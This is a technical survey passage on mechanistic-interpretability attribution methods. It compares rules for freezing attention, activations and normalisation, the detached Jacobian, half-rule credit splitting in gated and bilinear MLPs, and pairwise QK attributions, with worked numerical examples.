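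He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify treating attention weights as constants by pointing out that a head computes its attention pattern separately from what it copies. This is a good reason to analyse the two separately, as they do, but the pattern can still change when an experimenter removes something upstream.

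Differentiating through the softmax would bring the effect on the weights back in, but the credits would then no longer add up to the output. If we multiply all of a head's inputs by $c$, the values grow by a factor of $c$ and the scores by a factor of $c^2$, since queries and keys both grow. The total of gradient times input is the derivative at $c = 1$:

$$\sum_j a_j v_j + 2\sum_j a_j (s_j - \bar s)\, v_j$$

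where $s_j$ are the scores, $v_j$ the values, and $\bar s$ the average score under the attention weights. The extra term is twice the covariance between score and value. In the example, it brings the total to 2.59 for an output of 1.8. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give the same reason for freezing the weights: correlations between the inputs and the weights stop the credits from adding up.

### Activation functions

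ReLU multiplies a positive input by 1 and a negative one by 0, so freezing it means recording whether each neuron was on or off. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Swish, or SiLU, multiplies $z$ by a logistic function of $z$. In each case the multiplier is the ratio of output to input, $g(z)/z$, and the linearised function multiplies each piece of $z$ by it.

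Researchers have derived this ratio in several ways. Modarressi and colleagues draw a line from the origin through the neuron's actual operating point and use its slope. He and colleagues define an "Approximate Direct Contribution" for functions of the form $z\,\sigma(z)$ and hold the factor $\sigma(z)$ constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass credit backwards through a network.

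A less obvious route to the same rule goes through integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, apply it to the activation function alone, with zero as the baseline. For a neuron with input $z = \sum_j z_j$ and $g(0) = 0$, the credit of piece $j$ is

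$$z_j \int_0^1 g'(\alpha z)\, d\alpha = z_j\,\frac{g(z)}{z}$$

The ratio is therefore the average slope of the function between zero and $z$, which can differ a lot from its slope at $z$. For GELU at $z = 1$, the ratio is 0.84 and the tangent slope is 1.08. The table below shows the predictions from each when the input of 1 is the sum of two pieces, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Removed | Real fall in output | Predicted with the ratio | Predicted with the tangent slope |
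|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| 0.9 | 0.787 | 0.757 | 0.975 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |

The tangent is better for the small removal, but the ratio is better for the large one and is exact when we remove everything, as completeness requires.

For some negative inputs, the ratio and the tangent's slope have opposite signs. GELU dips below zero and reaches its minimum near $z = -0.75$. At $z = -1$ the ratio is 0.16, so a piece that raises the input gets positive credit, but the slope is −0.08, so a small increase in the input lowers the output. Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function always rises. They acknowledge that GELU doesn't, but ignore the exception because the values there are small. This is reasonable for any one neuron, but an MLP layer has thousands, so the errors could add up.

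ReLU doesn't have this problem while the neuron stays on, because the ratio of its output to its input equals its slope. But if removing a piece switches the neuron off, the output may not change by that piece's credit. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +3 from one piece and −2 from another, so its input and output are both 1. The ratio is 1, so the credits are 3 and −2. Removing the +3 makes the input −2 and the output 0, so the output falls by 1, not 3. Integrated gradients can't detect this because its path shrinks both pieces in proportion, so the input stays positive until it reaches zero and the neuron never switches off.

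The reverse case is a neuron that receives +2 and −3. The neuron is off, so its ratio is 0 and neither piece gets any credit, even though removing the −3 would turn the neuron on with an output of 2. The rule therefore gives no credit to a component whose only effect is to keep some neurons off.

Even an imperfect rule for the activations may be better than leaving out the MLPs, as earlier methods of this kind did. Modarressi and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They masked the words that a method ranked highest and measured the model's accuracy, which falls further when the ranking identifies more of the words the model relies on. Adding the ratio rule to GlobEnc, an earlier method, lowered the average accuracy after masking from 67.1% to 64.9%, a small improvement. Kobayashi and colleagues found that including the MLPs also changes which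 tokens appear to influence which. They measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between maps of token-to-token influence made with and without the MLPs. Averaged over layers, it was 0.21 for BERT-base and 0.15 for GPT-2.

### Sharing out a neuron's output with a softmax

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, freeze the normalisation and the attention weights in the usual way but treat MLP neurons differently. They keep each neuron's activation at its recorded value and then divide that value among the pieces. If piece $m$ contributes $z_m$ to the neuron's input, its share of the output is

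$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{z_{m'}}}$$

The shares sum to one, so the decomposition is still complete. But a share is never negative, even for a piece that lowers the neuron's input. For the ReLU neuron that receives +3 and −2, the rules compare as follows.

| | Piece +3 | Piece −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of output to input (DecompX, integrated gradients) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Softmax shares (DePass) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
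| Real fall in output when we remove the piece | 1 | −2 | – |

The softmax rule gives the +3 almost exactly the right credit, where the ratio is badly wrong. But it gives the −2 a small positive credit, even though removing the −2 would triple the neuron's output. The ratio gets the −2 right.

The softmax also gives a share of the output to pieces that contribute nothing to the neuron, because $e^0 = 1$. If one piece contributes +3 and nine others contribute 0, the first gets 69% of the output and the other nine split the remaining 31%.

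The credit also depends on how finely the analyst divides the input. Hong and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence about the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieus. The fragments "Dar", "rie" and "ux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, a total of 6.05, but the surname scores 4.12 when they treat it as a single piece from the start. A fixed linear map would make the two figures equal. DePass produces an exact sum, but its map from pieces to credits is not linear.

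Hong and colleagues describe the softmax as heuristic and justify it by its results. They compared it with two linear alternatives on factual prompts, using Llama-2-7b-chat. One alternative divides each activation in proportion to each piece's contribution, much like the ratio rule. When they masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, where a larger change is better, the probability of the right answer changed by 80.8% under the softmax and 59.4% under the proportional rule. When they kept only the highest-scoring half of the tokens, where a smaller change is better, it changed by 81.6% under the softmax and 92.3% under the proportional rule.

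This is good evidence that the softmax ranks the important tokens higher, at least on this model and dataset. A likely reason is that the ratio rule can credit a piece with several times the change that removing it would cause, as with the +3, and such errors could easily reorder the tokens. But a masking test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't test the weakness that the softmax introduces, which is that a token with a small positive score may actually have counted against the answer.

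### Biases

A bias doesn't come from any piece of the input, but it can be large enough to matter. If a ReLU neuron receives 5 from the input and has a bias of −4, it outputs 1. The ratio rule credits 5 to the input and −4 to the bias. If the bias is left out, the credits add up to 5, although the output is 1.

In their 2023 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues keep the biases as a term of their own. In the 2021 paper only the LayerNorm shift $\beta$ stands apart, and each token's piece includes the bias of the value vectors. Modarressi and colleagues wanted the credits of the input words alone to add up to the model's output, so they divide each bias among the words. The share of word $k$ is

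$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_{k'} |b \cdot z_{k'}|}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $z_k$ is the word's part of the vector to which the model adds it. Words whose vectors are long and lie along the direction of the bias get most of it. Because of the absolute value, a word that points against the bias gets as large a share as one that points with it. Suppose the neuron's input of 5 came from two words that contributed 3 and 2. They would take on −2.4 and −1.6 of the bias, leaving them with 0.6 and 0.4.

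Modarressi and colleagues chose this formula after preliminary comparisons, but other formulas would give equally exact sums. Leaving out the biases had only a slight effect on their masking tests. In one example, the words kept the same ranking, but the credits no longer showed correctly which words supported the predicted label and which opposed it. Special tokens such as the sentence separator also received too much weight. The biases seem to matter more for the sign and size of the credits than for their order. A separate term for the biases is more natural for predicting interventions, since removing a word or a head doesn't remove any part of a bias.

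Many recent open models have no biases in their linear layers, so the question doesn't arise for them.

### The detached Jacobian

Freezing all the nonlinear parts at once turns the whole network into one linear map. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed this map for a range of open models. He used PyTorch's detach operation, which leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. He detached the denominators of the normalisation layers, the attention weights and the nonlinear factors in the MLPs (for a gated layer he had to decide which of the two branches to freeze). The model's output stays the same, and its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is now the matrix of the frozen network. He calls this the detached Jacobian and writes it as $J^+$.

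For a prompt with embeddings $x_0^*, \dots, x_k^*$, the final vector $y^*$ from which the model computes its logits is

$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Each input token has its own matrix, which in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 rows and columns. Projecting a token's term in the sum onto a word's unembedding vector gives how much that token contributes to the word's logit. A token's matrix depends on the entire prompt, so the same word has a different matrix in every sentence.

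Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, with a compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 as the largest model. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), he repeated the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B, and the error fell below $10^{-13}$. Because the error shrinks in line with the precision of the arithmetic, it comes from rounding, and the decomposition itself is exact. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a vector far from the correct one.

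Computing the full set of matrices took about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B. For longer prompts, Golden computed only the most important directions of each matrix. The reconstruction was then no longer exact, but he could handle prompts of just over 400 tokens.

The tiny error shows that he froze everything that needed freezing and that the code works. It doesn't show that the matrices describe how the model arrived at its answer, because exact reconstruction at a single input is very easy to achieve. For example, we could set

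$$J_0 = \frac{y^* (x_0^*)^\top}{(x_0^*)^\top x_0^*}$$

and make all the other matrices zero. The sum would again equal $y^*$ exactly, and the first token would get all the credit for every prediction. The detached Jacobian is more believable than this because it uses the model's own weights and the attention pattern it really had. The reconstruction error can't tell the two apart.

### Exact at one point, inaccurate around it

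Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which he computed it. A short distance away, he writes, the matrices will be "extremely different because the manifold is highly curved". The paper's revised title reflects this by describing the models as pointwise linear. The original title described them as locally linear, which would normally mean linear in some neighbourhood of the input.

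A ReLU network without biases or normalisation is locally linear. Small changes to the input leave its on/off states the same, so one matrix is valid for a whole region of inputs. Golden took the idea for his method from image-denoising networks of this kind. In a transformer, however, the multipliers vary continuously with the input, so even a small change to the input changes them.

The frozen map is inaccurate even for very small changes in the input. If the input of a GELU neuron at $z = 1$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by $1.08\,\delta$, but the frozen rule predicts $0.84\,\delta$, which is about 22% too low however small $\delta$ is. The derivative of $f(x) = A(x)x$ has one part that comes from the change in $x$ and another that comes from the change in $A(x)$, and freezing discards the second part. The ordinary gradient is accurate for tiny changes, but its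 credits, unlike the frozen map's, don't add up to the output.

Ablation and patching lie between these two extremes. They usually change one component by a large amount and leave most of the input in place. The frozen network's terms sum exactly to the output, and the gradient is accurate for tiny changes, but neither property guarantees a good prediction of what an ablation or patch will do.

Golden suggests that the behaviour around a point matters less for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens and never points in between. This is fair if the aim is only to describe a single prediction, but an explanation usually also implies what would have happened otherwise. Replacing "John" with "Mary" moves the input a long way, and ablating a head puts the later layers into a state that may not correspond to any prompt.

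Golden also used a steering experiment to test the frozen map on an input other than the one it was computed for. He computed the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B's output described a Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as confirmation that the matrices capture real semantic content.

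The experiment shows that the matrices contain a direction that steers the model's output towards the bridge. It is weaker evidence that they credit each token correctly. Golden also found that the matrices have very low rank, meaning they map almost any input onto a few output directions. He measured this with the stable rank, which equals 1 for a matrix with only one output direction. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. If the matrices in the steering experiment were similar, they would have pushed the model towards the bridge almost regardless of the prompt, even if they wrongly divided the credit among the words of "The Golden Gate".

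## Dividing credit in gated and bilinear layers

Freezing the activation function is enough to make GPT-2's plain MLP linear. It isn't enough for a SwiGLU layer, which multiplies two projections of the same input. Take a single neuron with gate reading $g = x\,w_G$ and up-projection reading $u = x\,w_U$, where $w_G$ and $w_U$ are its columns of $W_G$ and $W_U$. Swish is its input times a sigmoid, so the neuron's activation is

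$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u = s\,g\,u, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If we freeze $s$ at its recorded value, $h$ is a constant times the product of two linear functions of $x$. To credit each piece of $x$, we therefore need a rule for splitting this product among the pieces.

### A product of two numbers

Suppose that $s = 1$, the gate is 2 and the up-projection is 3, so the neuron outputs 6. The derivative with respect to the gate is 3, and multiplying it by the gate's value gives 6. The same calculation for the up-projection gives 6, so gradient times input assigns a total credit of 12 to an output of 6. Freezing the gate and applying the half rule are two common ways to get the correct total. Freezing the gate gives all the credit to the up-projection, while the half rule gives each factor half of the product.

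| Rule | Gate (2) | Up-projection (3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Freeze the gate | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fall in output when the factor is set to zero | 6 | 6 | – |

Gradient times input gives attributions that don't sum to the output, but it exactly predicts the effect of removing either factor, because a product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed. No complete rule (one whose attributions sum to the output) can do this. Freezing the gate correctly predicts the effect of removing the other factor but predicts no effect from removing the gate. The half rule predicts half of each effect.

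The half rule agrees with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. To calculate it, we switch the factors on one at a time, note how much the output rises at each step, and average over all orders. If both factors start at zero, the output stays at zero until we switch on the second one, which gets the whole 6. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the product, here 3, whatever the sizes of the factors.

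They do make a difference if the starting point isn't zero. Suppose both factors equal 1 on some other prompt, and we want to explain why the output is 6 here and 1 there. Raising the gate from 1 to 2 adds 1 if the up-projection is still at 1, and 3 if it is already at 3, so the gate's Shapley value is 2. The up-projection adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. Together they account for the change of 5. For a general baseline $(g_0, u_0)$, the shares are

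$$(g-g_0)\,\frac{u+u_0}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad (u-u_0)\,\frac{g+g_0}{2}$$

and they always add up to $gu - g_0u_0$.

If we instead multiply each factor's change by its gradient at (2, 3), we get 3 and 4. Their total, 7, is too high by 2, which is the product of the two changes, (2 − 1)(3 − 1). Each figure again matches the effect of resetting one factor alone. Resetting only the gate to 1 lowers the output by 3, and resetting only the up-projection to 1 lowers it by 4.

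Under the half rule, the credits no longer add up to the total change here. In RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues multiply the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by a coefficient from the original prompt, and for a gate that coefficient is half the gradient. In this example the credits would be 1.5 and 2, which fall short of the total change and of both single resets. Making the credits add up to the total change would require averaging each factor over the two prompts, as in the formula above.

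### Pieces that feed both branches

In a real layer, the pieces are tokens, heads or earlier MLPs, and each usually contributes to both readings. If piece $p$ contributes $g_p$ to the gate and $u_p$ to the up-projection, the neuron's activation multiplies out to

$$h = s\sum_p g_p u_p \;+\; s\sum_{p<q}\big(g_p u_q + g_q u_p\big)$$

The terms in the first sum each belong to one piece. Those in the second are interactions, which disappear if either piece is missing.

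Suppose again that $s = 1$ and the readings are 2 and 3. Piece $p$ contributes 1 to the gate and 1 to the up-projection, and piece $q$ contributes 1 to the gate and 2 to the up-projection. Then $p$'s own term is 1, $q$'s is 2, and the interaction between them is 3.

| Rule | $p$ | $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Freeze the up-projection | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Half rule | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
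| Gradient times input | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fall in output when the piece is removed | 4 | 5 | – |

The complete rules all give each piece its own term and differ only in how they divide the interaction. The half rule splits the interaction equally, so it is the Shapley value for the pieces as well as for the factors. It also matches integrated gradients from a zero baseline, because scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the gradient of a product by $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ averages one half between 0 and 1. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the half rule gives a complete sum from one backward pass, without the repeated passes that numerical integration needs.

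The half rule underestimates the effect of removing a piece, and its relative error is larger for smaller pieces. If a piece supplies a fraction $r$ of both readings, removing it leaves $(1-r)^2$ of the output, so the output falls by a fraction $2r - r^2$. The half rule predicts $r$ and gradient times input predicts $2r$. For a piece that supplies 10% of each reading, the actual fall is 19%, while the half rule predicts 10% and gradient times input predicts 20%. For a piece that supplies 90%, the actual fall is 99%, and the predictions are 90% and 180%. Most heads and tokens are small pieces of the stream, so the half rule will often predict only about half of a component's effect through a gated layer.

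### How the double-counting compounds

Arora and colleagues derive the factor of two from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if scaling its input by $\alpha$ scales its output by $\alpha^k$. Differentiating $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x)$$

Gradient times input adds up to $k$ times the output, where $k = 1$ for a linear layer and $k = 2$ for a bilinear layer.

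Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. Doubling the input of one bilinear layer multiplies its output by 4, and the output of a second layer that reads the first grows 16-fold. A stack of $L$ bilinear layers without skip connections is thus a polynomial of degree $2^L$, and gradient times input overcounts by a factor of $2^L$. For 32 layers, the number in Llama-3.1-8B, the factor is about 4.3 billion.

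A transformer has skip connections, so its paths go through different numbers of gated layers, and each path has its own error. Suppose the stream holds a single number, and each of two layers squares the number and adds the result back. An input of 1 becomes 1 + 1 = 2 after the first layer and 2 + 4 = 6 after the second.

| Path | Half rule at each layer | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Around both layers | 1 | 1 |
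| Through layer 1 only | 1 | 2 |
| Through layer 2 only | 2 | 4 |
| Through both layers | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | 6 | 15 |

The credit has to be halved at each gated layer, because dividing everything by 15/6 at the end would correct the total but still give the path through both layers more than half of the credit.

The larger figures do, however, correctly predict the effect of small changes. If the input rises by 1%, the output rises by about 0.15, as the gradient sum of 15 implies, whereas the half rule implies a rise of 0.06. The half rule is correct for removing the whole input but underestimates the effect of small changes, and the shortfall grows with every gated layer on a path. A test that compares only the ranking of components, or the correlation between predicted and measured effects, can detect a shortfall that varies with depth but not one that is the same for all components.

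### The rules in use

Golden freezes the whole output of Swish, so a piece gets credit only for its contribution to the up-projection. This keeps the sum exact and makes the layer linear in one step. But a head that writes only in directions the gate reads gets no credit for switching the neuron on.

The half rule came to gated language models partly through work on Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer in which a gate multiplies the output of each block. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, showed that gradient times input doubles the credit at this gate. They correct it by rewriting the product of the two branches $z_A$ and $z_B$ as

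$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

where the subscript marks a detached quantity. This leaves $y$ unchanged but halves its gradient.

They also considered freezing the gate, but preferred halving because it stays closer to the gradient's direction. Halving scales both parts of the product's gradient equally, whereas freezing deletes one of them. In their masking tests, where higher scores are better, halving scored 1.98 on sentiment classification and 4.72 on images, compared with 1.58 and 3.59 for freezing.

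In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) use the same equal split in transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it as a uniform rule for any layer that multiplies two inputs, so it also covers products inside attention, including that of queries and keys. RelP applies the half rule to gated MLPs after freezing the sigmoid.

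Jantsch and colleagues make the split adjustable in Layer-wise Target Propagation, a method they first circulated under the title *Dual Path Attribution*. They describe the up-projection as a content pathway, which carries information, and the gate as a control pathway, which regulates it. In the notation used here, the credit of piece $p$ is

$$s\,\big(\mu_{\text{gate}}\; g_p\, u \;+\; \mu_{\text{up}}\; g\, u_p\big), \qquad \mu_{\text{gate}} + \mu_{\text{up}} = 1$$

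Setting $\mu_{\text{up}}$ to 1 gives Golden's rule for the MLP, and setting it to ½ gives the half rule. The sum is complete for any weights that add up to one, so we can't use completeness to choose between these rules.

Jantsch and colleagues tested different weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their score is high if the model still gives the same answer when they keep only the top-ranked pieces, but not when they remove those pieces. In one test on factual statements, they varied the weight on content in the attention and MLP layers together. Attribution to tokens worked best with 50–70% of the weight on content, and attribution to heads and neurons with about 20%.

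They also varied the MLP weights while keeping the attention weights at their default. The table gives some of the scores for tokens in film reviews and for components on the IOI task.

| Weight on the up-projection | Tokens, film reviews | Heads and neurons, IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4 | 144.4 |
| 0.2 | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 26.2 | 45.0 |

Putting all the weight on the up-projection was the worst setting in both cases, which counts against freezing the gate when the aim is to rank pieces by importance. Equal weights scored almost as well as the best setting for tokens (38.9, at a weight of 0.4), but over 40% below the best setting for components (153.4, at a weight of 0.1). Jantsch and colleagues recommend 0.5 as the default for all tasks, but suggest that adapting the weights to the task could bring substantial gains.

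### What could justify a fixed weight

Jantsch and colleagues argue that the weights must add up to one to conserve credit, and that equal weights are the natural choice without prior knowledge of the task. This explains why someone might start with ½, but gives no reason to think an equal split describes the network.

Symmetry is a better argument for equal weights. Once $s$ is a constant, exchanging the gate and up-projection matrices leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input. But under a rule that freezes the gate, the exchange can change the pieces' credits. In the example above, $p$ would get 3 instead of 2. Equal weights are the only fixed weights that avoid this change.

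The unfrozen neuron isn't symmetric, though, because $s$ depends on the gate and not on the up-projection. If the gate's reading falls from 2 to 1, Swish falls from 1.76 to 0.73, a drop of 1.03. With the sigmoid frozen, the predicted drop is only 0.88, because the sigmoid acts as a third factor that gets no credit. This may partly explain why heads and neurons did better with more weight on the gate, but nobody seems to have tested it. For some negative readings, freezing the sigmoid instead overstates the change.

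We can also read the weights used to divide credit as an assumption about the values the gate and up-projection would otherwise have had. These values are the baseline in the Shapley formula. In the 2 × 3 example, the gate is 2 and the up-projection is 3. With a baseline of 2 for the gate and 0 for the up-projection, the up-projection gets all 6, as it does when we freeze the gate. With a baseline of 0 for the gate and 3 for the up-projection, the gate gets all 6. If both baselines are 0, they get equal shares. A baseline of 0 for the gate and 1.8 for the up-projection gives the gate 2 × (3 + 1.8)/2 = 4.8, which is 80% of the credit, and leaves 20% for the up-projection.

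Using the same weights for every neuron makes this baseline the same fraction of each neuron's present value, and there is no obvious reason for that to hold. Some neurons' gates may be open on nearly every prompt, so that the up-projection accounts for most of the variation, while other neurons' gates may rarely open. An analyst who compares two prompts doesn't need a fixed weight, because the values on the second prompt provide a baseline for each neuron.

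Equal splitting also causes a problem when a product has more than two factors, because the credit each factor gets depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first computes 2 × 3, equal splitting gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it first computes 3 × 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Removing any one factor lowers the result by 24 in either order. With a baseline of zero, each factor's Shapley value is 8 in either order, so splitting each product equally doesn't give the Shapley values for the full three-factor product.

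To show that this can happen in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers from attention layers without a softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's credits for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical credits for both, but this consistency did not make the credits faithful, since their correlation with the effects of removing single pixels was −0.37. AttnLRP's correlations with those effects were close to zero.

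Any particular transformer has a fixed order of multiplication, so the half rule gives a definite answer. But gated layers feed one another, so the answer partly depends on how the architecture groups its products. The choice of overall attribution method also matters a lot in practice. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between component scores from RelP and from a method that averages gradients between two prompts.

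### Keeping the pairwise terms

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards the cross-derivatives between components and may be less faithful where components interact strongly. The alternative is to report the interactions without dividing them. For the pieces $p$ and $q$ above, this gives 1 for $p$, 2 for $q$ and 3 for their interaction. These terms add up to 6 and also predict the effect of every removal. Removing $p$ loses 1 + 3, removing $q$ loses 2 + 3, and removing both loses all 6. Completeness and ablation therefore no longer conflict, as long as the sigmoid stays frozen.

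The drawback is the large number of terms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream entering the last MLP is a sum of 1,056 pieces (the embedding and the outputs of 1,024 heads and 31 earlier MLPs), which gives about 557,000 pairs for that one layer at one position. Two gated layers in sequence give products of up to four pieces, and three give products of up to eight.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, make the pairwise terms easier to study by changing the model. They train MLPs that have no activation function and simply multiply two projections of the input. No sigmoid is left to freeze, so the products are exact for every input and the analyst can study the weights without choosing a prompt. For one neuron,

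$$h(x) = (x\,w_G)(x\,w_U) = x\,B\,x^\top, \qquad B = w_G\, w_U^\top$$

The entry $B_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction between input coordinates $i$ and $j$. Stacking these matrices and applying the down-projection gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, with one matrix for each output coordinate. We can include biases by adding an input coordinate that is always 1, so that each bias has interactions like any other piece.

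Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. Pearce and colleagues drop the antisymmetric part because it contributes nothing when the same $x$ appears on both sides. This is another argument for the half rule, which gives a piece $p$ the credit $x\,B_{\text{sym}}\,p^\top$ and so uses only the symmetric part. Freezing the gate gives $p$ the credit $x\,B\,p^\top$, which includes the antisymmetric part, so the division of credit depends partly on weights that have no effect on the output.

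The full tensor is large. For a stream of width 768, as in GPT-2 small, it would have 453 million entries, more than three times the number of parameters in the whole of GPT-2 small. Symmetry removes almost half of them. Fortunately, an analyst rarely needs all of it. Choosing one direction in the output, such as the difference between two unembedding vectors, reduces the tensor to a single symmetric matrix $Q$ with 768 rows and columns. Pearce and colleagues then decompose $Q$ into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

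$$x\,Q\,x^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x\,v_i)^2$$

This sum has no interaction terms. The eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, so if we remove the part of $x$ that lies along one of them, we lose exactly that eigenvector's term and leave the others unchanged. The contributions are complete and also match every single removal, which is impossible when the pieces are the two factors. For the product of 2 and 3, the decomposition is

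$$2\times3 = \frac{(2+3)^2}{4} - \frac{(2-3)^2}{4} = 6.25 - 0.25$$

The analyst can no longer choose which pieces receive credit. Credit goes to the sum and difference of the two factors or, in a real layer, to directions in the stream that may mix many heads and tokens. These directions also change with the output that the analyst wants to explain. Because each eigenvector's term is a square, it has the same value for a pattern $x$ and its opposite $-x$.

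In small models, a few eigenvectors often account for most of what a bilinear layer computes. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were large, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The strongest eigenvectors resembled parts of the digit, such as the horizontal top stroke of a 5. They also tried a puzzle in which the network has to recognise images that resemble either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Only one eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue, and it computed this similarity.

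They found a more linguistic interaction in a small language model, where a circuit reverses the sentiment of the next token if the current one is a negation such as "not". Dividing the credit between negation and sentiment hides that each changes the other's effect, whereas a pairwise term shows this directly.

Bilinear MLPs, which leave out the activation function, perform nearly as well as ordinary gated ones. Pearce and colleagues report that they reach the same loss for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. But the exact tensor isn't available for existing SwiGLU models, where the analyst has to freeze the sigmoid and so gets a different matrix $Q$ for every input. In a deep model with bilinear MLPs, the analyst still has to freeze normalisation and attention, and the pairwise description is exact only within a single layer.

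## Attributing the attention pattern itself

Freezing the attention weights leaves out why each head attends where it does, which on some prompts is most of what we want to know. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its attribution graphs show how features (directions in a model's activations that often match a recognisable concept) feed into one another on a given prompt.

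The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it copied from that token. It probably did so because the word just before that token, "Aunt", matches the current word, but this match affects the output only through the attention pattern.

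The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces the answer to features on and just after the "B" in the list. The graph leaves out the most important step, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and call their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

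### Splitting a score into pairs

The softmax makes attention weights hard to split, but the scores that go into it are much simpler. With $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, the score of key position $j$ at query position $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

This is linear in the stream at each of the two positions. If $c_{p,i}$ is what component $p$ wrote at position $i$, with the normalisation frozen, then

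$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_p \sum_q c_{p,i}\, W_{QK}\, c_{q,j}^\top$$

Each term belongs to one component on the query side and one on the key side, and the terms add up exactly to the score. If we remove a component from the query side, the score changes by the sum of that component's terms. In models that rotate their queries and keys, the matrix depends on the distance between positions, but the score for any one pair of positions is still bilinear.

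If the query and key sides each have $n$ components, an attention score has $n^2$ terms. The stream that enters layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a sum of 118 pieces (the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLPs), so each score of Name Mover 9.9 has 13,924 terms. Every head computes 105 scores for a 14-token sentence.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features as the pieces and call the terms QK attributions. They get the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to approximate the stream as a sum of a few active feature vectors. The approximation is imperfect, so each side also has a bias and an error term, which are paired in the same way as features. The analyst then ranks the pairs by size. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that each feature pair's term is the product of the two activations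 and a number that depends only on the weights, so that number is the same for every prompt, apart from the effect of normalisation.

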